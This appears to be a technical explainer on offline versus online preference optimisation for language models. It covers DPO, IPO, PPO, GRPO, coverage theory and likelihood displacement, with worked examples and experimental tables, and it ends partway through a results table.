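# Offline Preference Optimisation and Online Reinforcement Learning: Exploration and the Bradley-Terry Assumption

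## How a language model learns from pairwise preferences

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. A model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus (pretraining), and then usually learns to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Developers then take two answers to the same question, ask a person or another AI model to pick the better one, and repeat this many thousands of times. Training on these choices makes the model more likely to write the sort of answer that was preferred. One reason to use this method is that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes.

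Offline methods train on a fixed collection of judged pairs. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues. Online methods have the model generate new responses during training and score those. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the classic example. Most methods of both kinds assume that judges choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model. Whether that assumption is right is a separate question from where the training data come from, though people easily confuse the two. A method can have a problem with either one alone.

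### Policy, reference model and preference pair

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token has a probability that depends on the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y | x). In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a policy, and researchers use the same word for the language model being trained.

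The reference model, π_ref, is the model that training starts from, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. A frozen copy of it serves as a yardstick. For any response, the log-ratio

ρ(y) = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

measures how far the policy has moved on that response. It is zero at the start. A value of +2 means that the policy is now about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the response, and a value of −3 means that it is about one twentieth as likely.

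A preference pair consists of a prompt, a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l. In the standard recipe, the reference model generates both responses. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the true preference for y over y′ as the probability that a randomly chosen human picks y. This probability can be 70% even when every rater is certain of their choice, because raters may disagree with each other. Each label is a single sample of these choices, so it doesn't show how close the preference was.

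### The Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952, long before anyone had a chatbot to tune. It gives every response one score, r, and makes the probability of winning depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(a) − r(b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three has a 95% chance. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predictions. The model assumes that real preferences follow this curve, which may or may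 not be true.

Nobody observes the scores, so developers estimate them by fitting a reward model. This is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response. The fitting is maximum likelihood, meaning a search for the scores under which the recorded verdicts are most probable. In practice, training minimises the average over all pairs of

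−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The loss on a pair is 0.11 if the reward model gives the actual winner a 90% chance, and 2.30 if it gives the winner a 10% chance. Minimising this loss is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. Azar and colleagues note that if the true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted probabilities converge on the true ones as the data grows.

### Reward minus a penalty for moving

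A reward model is only half of the job, because something still has to change the policy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the approach that DPO set out to simplify, looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average log-ratio ρ(y) over responses sampled from the policy. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. A reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was fitted on, and without the penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

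This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Under the best policy, the probability of each response is the reference model's probability, π_ref(y | x), multiplied by an exponential of the reward, exp( r(x, y) / β ), and divided by a normalising constant, Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

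The proof starts by dividing the objective by β and flipping its sign, which turns the task into minimising the average of log(π / π_ref) − r/β. Moving the reward term inside the logarithm gives log( π / (π_ref × exp(r/β)) ). Dividing the denominator by Z(x) makes it a probability distribution, π_opt, and leaves a separate term, −log Z(x), that does not depend on the policy. The rest of the average is the KL divergence between π and π_opt, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

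Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the best policy gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. With β = 0.1, it makes the better response about 22,000 times as likely as the other. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the best policy does too, however high the reward.

This solution cannot be computed directly because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could generate. The objective also can't be differentiated through the sampling of a response, because the response consists of discrete tokens. RLHF therefore approaches the solution by trial and error. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO adjusts the policy's probabilities.

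### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards. If a reward function determines an optimal policy, then an optimal policy also reveals the reward function behind it. Taking logarithms of the solution gives

log π_opt(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y) / β − log Z(x)

and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β × log Z(x)

The troublesome constant is still there. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Writing ρ_opt for the log-ratio of the optimal policy,

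r(x, a) − r(x, b) = ( β ρ_opt(a) + β log Z(x) ) − ( β ρ_opt(b) + β log Z(x) ) = β ρ_opt(a) − β ρ_opt(b)

Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Putting the result back into the Bradley-Terry formula yields a preference probability that contains no reward model and no intractable sum:

P(a preferred to b) = σ( β ρ_opt(a) − β ρ_opt(b) )

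The last step replaces the unknown optimal policy with the policy under training and fits it by maximum likelihood, exactly as one would fit a reward model. The loss on one pair is

DPO loss = −log σ( β ρ(y_w) − β ρ(y_l) )

This loss is the reward-model loss above with the score replaced by β times the log-ratio. The policy therefore acts as its own reward model, and β ρ(y) is called the implicit reward. As long as the reference model gives every response positive probability, every reward function corresponds to some policy in this way, up to a shift that is the same for all responses to a prompt. Such a shift affects neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

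Partway through training with β = 0.1, the paper's default, the log-ratio might be +2 for the winner of a pair and −3 for the loser. The implicit rewards are then 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The predicted probability that the winner is preferred is σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. At the start of training, both log-ratios were zero, the prediction was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69, so the policy has made some progress on this pair. To predict the winner with 95% confidence, it would need a gap of about 29 nats between the two log-ratios, which is only about a tenth of a nat per token when spread over 300 tokens.

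Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight that depends on how badly the implicit rewards order the pair. For the pair above, the weight is β × 0.38, down from β × 0.5 at the start, and it shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts without this weight, it produced long strings of the word "when".

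### The squared loss of IPO

DPO's loss never reaches zero. However wide the gap on a pair becomes, widening it further still lowers the loss a little. Azar and colleagues proposed an alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), with a fixed target for the gap:

IPO loss = ( ρ(y_w) − ρ(y_l) − 1/(2τ) )²

Here τ has the same role as β in DPO. With τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5 nats. The pair in the worked example has a gap of 2 − (−3) = 5, so its IPO loss is zero and training on it leaves the gap unchanged, whereas DPO would keep widening it. If the gap grew to 8, IPO would reduce it towards 5.

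The formula comes from a different objective, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives as maximising the probability that the policy's response beats one drawn from a fixed comparison policy, minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The derivation uses preference probabilities directly, without Bradley-Terry scores.

Papers scale the target differently, which matters when comparing their coefficients. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) multiplies the gap by the coefficient and sets a target of one half, which is equivalent to setting a target of one half divided by the coefficient for the gap itself. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set the target at one, so the target gap is twice as large for the same coefficient.

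### PPO, GRPO and online DPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO is applied to a language model, the current policy writes a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. A per-token penalty for drifting from the reference model, the KL penalty, is subtracted from the score. Another network, the value function, learns to predict how much reward to expect from each point in a text. A token's advantage is the amount by which the outcome was better than predicted, and training makes tokens with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. PPO takes several such steps on each batch, so the policy soon differs from the one that wrote the batch. To limit this difference, PPO computes the ratio between each token's new and old probability and removes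 any incentive to push it beyond 1 ± ε, with ε typically 0.2. In the robot experiments, where a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it, mostly because of a very low score on one task. Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the one that wrote the latest batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from its starting point over the whole of training.

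Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the value function, a network that is usually about as large as the policy and is hard to train well because the reward arrives only at the last token. Instead, the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, 64 in the original experiments. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response gets that same advantage. If one response out of four earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, its advantage is about +1.73 and the others' are about −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from those rewards. The original version keeps PPO's clipping and adds the KL penalty directly to the loss, while some later work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omits the penalty.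 That work also takes its rewards from a verifier, a program that checks the answer by rule, so it uses no preferences and doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption.

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but changes where the preference pairs come from. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the current policy writes two responses at each step, a second language model picks the better one, and the policy trains on that pair. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds pairs from scores instead. With a reward model, it uses the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses in a group as winner and loser. With a verifier on maths problems, it pairs a random correct answer with a random incorrect one, and skips the prompt if the answers are all right or all wrong.

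### What "offline" and "online" can mean

The words "offline" and "online" cover three choices in a training recipe, and each can be made separately.

One difference between offline and online methods is which model generates the responses. In standard DPO, the reference model generates them before training begins, so the pairs start as samples from the policy but become less representative of it as training changes it. Many projects instead reuse public datasets whose responses came from another model, so the pairs don't represent the policy even at the start. As a partial remedy in that case, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses. In PPO, GRPO and online DPO, the current policy generates the responses.

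The labeller can be a person, a language model acting as judge, a reward model or a verifier. A reward model scores new responses, but its scores derive entirely from earlier human judgements. A PPO run can therefore score a million new responses without any new human judgements.

Methods also differ in how often the data change. Lanchantin and colleagues vary this by having a copy of the policy write the responses and giving the copy the policy's latest weights every s training steps. Training is online when s is 1, offline when the copy is never updated, and semi-online for anything in between, such as the 5, 10 and 100 steps they tried. Responses and labellers can also change on different schedules. For example, an iterative variant of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* periodically retrains the reward model on new data from the policy's outputs, mixed with 10% of the older data.

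| Method | Who writes the responses | Who or what judges them | How often new responses arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and IPO, standard form | Reference model or other models | People or an AI judge, before training | Never |
| Semi-online DPO | A copy of the policy, some steps old | Reward model or verifier | At each refresh of the copy |
| Online DPO | Current policy, two or more per prompt | AI judge, reward model or verifier | Every step |
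| PPO | Current policy | Reward model fitted to earlier labels | Every batch, with several updates per batch |
| GRPO | Current policy, a group per prompt | Reward model or verifier | Every batch, often with one update per batch |

Papers use "offline" and "online" in different senses. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, by Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, uses "offline" only for algorithms that see nothing but a fixed dataset of responses and the preferences among them. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), uses "off-policy" and "on-policy" for who wrote the responses, and "offline" and "online" for whether the dataset is fixed. Azar and colleagues describe learning from human preferences in general as an "offline contextual bandit problem", in which the learner picks one action per situation using data it already has. That description includes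 RLHF, but RLHF is offline only in the sense that the human labels are fixed, since its policy writes new responses throughout training. The same PPO run is therefore offline in one paper and online in another, and a claim that "offline" training falls short means little unless one knows whether the responses, the labels or both were fixed beforehand.

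## What a fixed set of pairs leaves undetermined

The DPO loss on a pair depends only on the difference between the winner's log-ratio and the loser's. It does not determine how much of the policy's probability stays on those two responses and how much goes to all the other responses the policy could generate.

### An example with three responses

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses. The reference model writes responses 1 and 2 with probability 0.5 each and never writes response 3. The dataset contains one pair, in which response 1 beat response 2. If the policy writes them with probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which is zero whenever b is zero and a is positive. The loss is therefore zero both for a policy that always writes response 1 and for one that writes response 1 a tenth of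 the time and response 3 the rest of the time. PPO cannot end up at the second policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that writes something the reference model never writes.

This example depends heavily on a probability of zero, but a real language model gives every text some probability, and real raters disagree. Suppose instead that the reference probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, that β is 0.1, and that responses 1 and 2 have rewards of 1 and 0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 73% of raters then prefer response 1. With many such verdicts on this one pair, the DPO loss is lowest when β times the gap between the two log-ratios equals 1. The gap is then 10 nats, so response 1 must be e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as response 2. This is the only condition the loss imposes, and all three trained policies in this table meet it.

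| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | DPO loss | KL from reference | Objective if response 3 has reward 0 | Objective if it has reward 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Policy A | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0% | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Policy B | 10% | 0.0005% | 90% | 0.58 | 3.27 | −0.23 | 1.12 |
| Online learner | 14% | 0.0006% | 86% | 0.58 | 3.05 | −0.16 | 1.12 |

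The last two columns give the KL-penalised objective that both DPO and RLHF are meant to maximise. If response 3 is worthless, policy B is far worse than policy A, and worse than no training. If response 3 has a reward above about 1.28, policy B is better than policy A. Response 3 was never compared with another response, so we cannot tell from the data which policy is better.

The online learner in the last row has a reward model fitted to the same pair. Suppose this model scores responses 1 and 2 at 1 and 0, but wrongly scores response 3 at 1.5. The best policy under these scores weights each response by its reference probability times exp(r/β). The weights are about 10,800 for response 1, 0.49 for response 2 and 65,400 for response 3, so response 3 gets about 86% of the probability. The objective is 1.12 under the reward model's scores, but its true value is −0.16 if response 3 is worthless.

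Online training has replaced an undetermined answer with the reward model's estimate. Policy B is also the exact RLHF solution for a reward model that scores response 3 at 1.54. Xu and colleagues prove that the policies RLHF can reach are a strict subset of those that minimise the DPO loss, but the subset is strict only because one response has zero reference probability. If every response has nonzero reference probability, each DPO solution corresponds to some reward model. In practice, RLHF differs because it uses a particular reward model, which can be checked for errors, and applies its KL penalty to the responses the policy generates.

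The solution DPO reaches depends on the network. If each response had its own adjustable logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability), gradient descent would raise the logit of response 1, lower that of response 2 by the same amount, and leave that of response 3 unchanged. By the time the gap between the first two logits reached 10 nats, response 3's probability would have fallen from 2% to about 0.03%, and no problem would have been apparent.

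Real networks share parameters between responses, so training on one pair also changes the probabilities of responses outside it. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses, using preference data that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave some uncovered responses high scores, but PPO's KL penalty limited the effect of those scores, and PPO found the best policy.

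If a very good response is missing from the data, the DPO loss contains no term that specifically raises its probability. A gradient step on the loss can still change that probability, and the requirement that probabilities add up to one is enough by itself to cause this. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that the step leaves the probability of an absent response unchanged, but the proof updates each response's log-ratio separately, ignoring both this requirement and the shared parameters.

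### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this kind of example into a general theory. Their global coverage condition requires a constant C_glo such that, for every possible policy π, every prompt and every response,

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_glo

"Every possible policy" includes one that always produces the reference model's least likely response, so C_glo is one divided by the smallest reference probability. In the example above it is 50. For text it is far larger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 responses of ten tokens, so at least one of them has a probability of about 10^−47 or less, which makes C_glo at least about 10^47.

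Local coverage requires the same inequality only for policies within a chosen KL divergence of the reference model, with a constant C_local that is never larger than C_glo and may be much smaller.

Song and colleagues then bound how far each method's policy can fall short of the best one. Both bounds depend on ε, the mean squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference model. For DPO, whose learned reward is the implicit one, the shortfall is at most proportional to C_glo × √ε. For RLHF, it is at most proportional to C_local × √ε, provided the reward model's scores stay between −R and R.

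Bounded scores limit how far RLHF can move the policy from the reference model. The reference model has no KL penalty, so a policy that beats it on the RLHF objective must gain at least enough reward to offset its own penalty. Scores between −R and R allow a gain of at most 2R, so the KL divergence is at most 2R/β, and only policies within that distance need coverage.

DPO has no such limit. Song and colleagues prove that whenever global coverage fails, some policy has an objective of minus infinity even though its implicit reward is accurate on the reference model's responses. Their construction again uses three responses, of which the reference model writes only two. They lower the best policy's implicit rewards for those two by √ε, so the mean squared error is exactly ε. This multiplies each of the two probabilities by exp(−√ε/β), and the third response must receive the remaining probability.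 With β = 0.1 and an error of 0.01 in each reward, the third response receives 9.5% of the probability. The KL divergence is infinite because the reference model never writes that response.

This result is stronger than the counterexample of Xu and colleagues, which requires raters who always agree and allows the implicit reward to be arbitrarily wrong. Here the rewards are bounded and almost exactly right wherever there are data. A similar construction works for IPO, so setting a fixed target for the gap does not solve the problem.

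The theory has limits of its own, some of which Song and colleagues point out:

- Minus infinity requires a reference probability of exactly zero. With tiny positive probabilities the loss is finite, and what remains is a comparison between two upper bounds, which doesn't prove that RLHF does better in any particular case.
- RLHF would fail in the same way if its reward model could output unlimited scores. Developers usually clip or normalise rewards, so the assumption is a fair one, but it is doing much of the work.
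- A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a good policy. The online learner in the table is only 3.05 nats from the reference model, far inside the limit of 30 nats that the formula gives for scores of up to 1.5, and it still writes the wrong response 86% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound under a weaker condition for a family of offline losses that includes DPO and IPO. The condition is that the error in the policy's log-probabilities on the best policy's responses is at most a constant times the error on the data. But they also assume that the log-probabilities of all policies are bounded, which excludes the case that produces the infinite penalty. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a worst-case lower bound, in terms of coverage, for any purely offline method, so a better loss cannot entirely remove the dependence on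 coverage. If another language model wrote the responses, the relevant coverage is that model's. The same paper cites worst-case results in which even online learners need enormous numbers of samples if they start from a reference model with poor coverage.

### Why the KL penalty needs the policy's own responses

The DPO derivation starts from an objective with a KL penalty, yet the resulting policy can drift without limit from the reference policy. This can happen because the penalty averages over the current policy's own responses. Estimating KL(π ‖ π_ref) therefore requires sampling from that policy, but DPO evaluates log-ratios only on the responses in its dataset.

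Response 3 contributes 0.9 × log(0.9/0.02), or about 3.43 nats, to Policy B's KL divergence, and the other two responses together contribute −0.16. Someone who looked only at the responses in the pair would see two negative log-ratios, but not that the policy had moved most of its probability to response 3.

Offline data are enough to estimate the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), because it averages over responses from the reference model, but it is a poor substitute. Policy B gives response 3 much more probability than the reference model does, but the reference model writes that response only 2% of the time, so it contributes little to the average. As Song and colleagues remark, the common claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent assumes an implicit reward that is correct on every response. Supervised learning can at best make that reward accurate on average over the kind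 of responses in the data.

### When both probabilities fall

During DPO training, the probability of the winning response often falls, but the loss still improves because the losing response's probability falls faster. In the previous section's worked example, the winner's log-ratio was +2 and the loser's was −3. Log-ratios of −10 and −15 would give exactly the same loss, although the winner would then be about 22,000 times less likely than under the reference model. *C2-DPO* (2025) calls the problem underspecified because training must learn two probabilities with only one constraint on them. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that driving the loser's probability to zero minimises the loss whatever happens to the winner's probability.

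*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) traces the fall in the winner's probability, which it calls likelihood displacement, to the way a network represents text. If each response had its own logit, a gradient step on a single pair would always make the winner more likely. A language model instead turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and computes each token's logit as the inner product of that embedding and the token's own vector. Training the model to prefer one token over another moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's. Any other token whose vector points in that direction also gains, and it may gain more than the winner.

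Suppose one coordinate of these vectors measures how affirmative a token is: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives +1, a step towards "Yes". If the three tokens start at 10%, 80% and 10%, and training moves the hidden embedding two units in that direction, they end at about 0.2%, 13% and 87%. "No" is now 59 times as likely as "Never", up from 8 times, but "Yes" has become the most likely answer.

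Real models behave similarly. Razin and colleagues took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, and then ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses. They recorded the largest drop in the winner's probability, averaged over ten runs. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. Some drops were harmless. For example, when the same model was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it shifted to other spellings of "yes". IPO produced similar results.

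For longer responses, they derive a measure of how likely a pair is to cause displacement, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings along the winning response and H_l the sum along the losing one,

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. The researchers sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The log-probabilities of the preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict displacement.

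The most worrying experiment in "Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" concerns safety training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, which already refused most unsafe requests, each wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt, and refusals were labelled as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO cut Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, although the only aim of the training was to make the models refuse. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Because the models had written these responses themselves just before training, stale data from another model did not cause the drop, and a single round of self-written pairs does not prevent likelihood displacement, in which preferred responses become less probable during training.

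Displacement can also be a good sign. If raters always prefer the shorter of two summaries, the ideal summary may be shorter than any in the data, and a policy that moves towards it makes both responses in each pair less likely. Song and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple model where the reward is a linear function of a response's features. When the data cover all the relevant features, DPO can raise the probability of a best response that is absent from the data without raising the probability of any response in the data.

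Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) construct the opposite case in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. In one version of their example, the reference model writes responses A, B, C and D with probabilities of 50%, 5%, 5% and 40%. A has a reward of 0.5 and D has 0. Either B or C has a reward of 1 and the other has 0, but by chance neither appears in the data, so the learner has to pick one without knowing which is better. If it picks wrongly, DPO with β = 0.1 puts 94% of the probability on a response with zero reward, while A falls to 6% and D to almost nothing. Every response in the data has become less likely, just as in the good case. Watching the two log-probabilities during training is therefore not enough to tell whether the model is generalising well, and one also has to look at what it now writes.

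### Penalising drift on the policy's own samples

The most direct repair is hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), proposed by Song and colleagues, which keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated online. At each step, the algorithm samples responses from the current policy, computes their log-ratios against the reference model, and updates the policy to lower the average. Nobody labels or scores these responses, so HyPO needs neither a reward model nor a value network. In the three-response example, a small KL penalty would leave response 3 with about 4% of the probability, close to its original share.

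The HyPO paper compared HyPO with DPO on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, and measured the KL divergence from the reference model for both methods.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The gains on general chat were smaller. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that measures win rates corrected for response length, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 26.0% before preference training, 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, it scored 8.10 before preference training, 7.75 with DPO and 8.09 with HyPO. The researchers trained only the last four layers in these chat experiments because they lacked computing power.

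HyPO's summaries still had a lower win rate than PPO's. Song and colleagues think this hints that coverage theory does not fully explain the advantage of online training, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than an implicit one. HyPO is also less convenient than DPO because it generates text during training, which is slow. Its penalty measures distance from the reference model, so it does not distinguish good new responses from bad ones.

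### A stronger penalty without new samples

Huang and colleagues keep training fully offline and replace the KL divergence instead. Their method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses the log-ratio of a response, χPO uses the ratio plus the log-ratio:

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) + log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

This corresponds to an objective with two penalties, the usual KL divergence and the χ²-divergence, which grows with the average of π/π_ref over the policy's responses. The χ²-divergence is used because this average determines how much a reward error can grow. The average reward error over the policy's responses equals the average, over the reference model's responses, of the error times π/π_ref. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most the root mean squared error on the reference model's responses times the square root of the policy's average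 π/π_ref. Penalising that average therefore penalises a policy for relying on rewards that the data cannot support, which reinforcement learning researchers call pessimism.

The change penalises large increases in a rare response's probability much more heavily. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as before. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is around 11 times. With the mixed penalty and the same faulty reward model, the online learner in the table would have given response 3 about 11% of the probability instead of 86%.

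χPO also has a better guarantee. Huang and colleagues show that the number of pairs χPO needs to match a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, whereas the number DPO needs depends on the worst-covered policy it might have chosen. The proof assumes that the implicit rewards of all responses, including those outside the data, stay within a limited range. This assumption excludes policy B, because under χPO's formula, giving 90% of the probability to response 3 would imply a reward about 5 points above that of response 1, compared with only 0.54 under DPO's formula. The χPO loss itself still compares only the two responses in each pair.

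In experiments on the Reddit summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, χPO's advantage depended on how strongly the model was optimised. Performance was measured by win rate against a baseline, with GPT-4o as judge.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
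| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At DPO's usual settings, in the first row, the difference is within the noise. χPO is useful because poorly chosen settings hurt its performance much less, but the experiment gives little reason to expect it to improve on carefully tuned DPO.

Several other proposals also constrain responses outside the pairs:

- *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) restores a regulariser over all possible responses, which gives unseen responses a common baseline. Computing it exactly would mean going through every text, so the method uses an approximation.
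- *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) blames displacement on the missing normalisation of the implicit reward and adds a term whose corrections fall mainly on unlikely tokens.
- *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for other divergences that keep the convenient DPO derivation and avoid displacement.
- *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) first fits an explicit reward model, or several, and then trains the policy offline so that its implicit rewards match those scores.

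The distillation method accepts the same bargain as RLHF, in that a reward model's guesses fill the gaps in the data.

### Adding imitation, or choosing better pairs

A very common repair that takes fewer resources is to add a supervised term, −log π(y_w | x), to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability on the winning response. In the three-response example, this term is nearly zero for policy A and 2.3 for policy B, so it distinguishes them. But it favours whatever is in the data, so it would still favour policy A even if response 3 were the better answer.

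The evidence on this repair is mixed. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, adding a supervised term prevented the fall in refusals, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate more. Huang and colleagues prove that a related version, which imitates samples from the reference model, lacks χPO's guarantee unless the set of possible policies meets a convexity condition, which language models do not. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that its own method, MixDPO, which keeps the difficult pairs and arranges training as a curriculum, did better than two modified losses of this general kind with Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback. Discarding the pairs that cause displacement may therefore waste useful data.

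Pan and colleagues tested whether the winning or losing response in a pair matters more. They started from an 8-billion-parameter model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, used a reward model to rank five responses per prompt, and built DPO datasets from different combinations. On UltraFeedback prompts, when the loser was always the worst response, improving the winner from low quality to the best available raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the winner was always the best response, the score stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% as the loser changed. When they held the winners fixed and changed only the size of the quality gap, the scores differed by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

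This does not necessarily contradict the advice of Razin and colleagues to use clearly different responses, because the two groups used different measures, and a dataset can do well on one but badly on the other. Pan and colleagues varied quality as judged by a reward model, and two responses of similar quality can still differ greatly in content. Razin and colleagues measured how similar the responses were inside the network, and the failures they found came from pairs such as two refusals of the same request.

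Good winners also do not determine the policy's probabilities for responses missing from the data. Pan and colleagues derive a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss when winners and losers are drawn independently. It multiplies each response's reference probability by a power of the ratio between how often the response appears as a winner and how often as a loser. For a response that never appears, that ratio is zero divided by zero. Adding some of the model's own responses to the training data helped, mostly when the winners were already good. When the model's responses made up 10% of the training mix, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with high-quality winners, and from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones.

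## Experiments that compare offline and online training

Coverage theory explains how offline training can go wrong, but not how much performance it loses in practice. This is difficult to measure because online and offline runs often differ in their loss function, labels, computing time and tuning, as well as in which model writes the responses.

### Refreshing the model that writes the responses

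Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline, semi-online and online DPO by varying how often they updated the copy of the policy that generated the training responses, and they also ran GRPO. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Even the offline run used responses from this starting model, so it wasn't disadvantaged by training on another model's responses.

In the maths experiments, a verifier checked each final answer against a known one. The researchers then generated 50 solutions to each test problem and averaged the accuracy.

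| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
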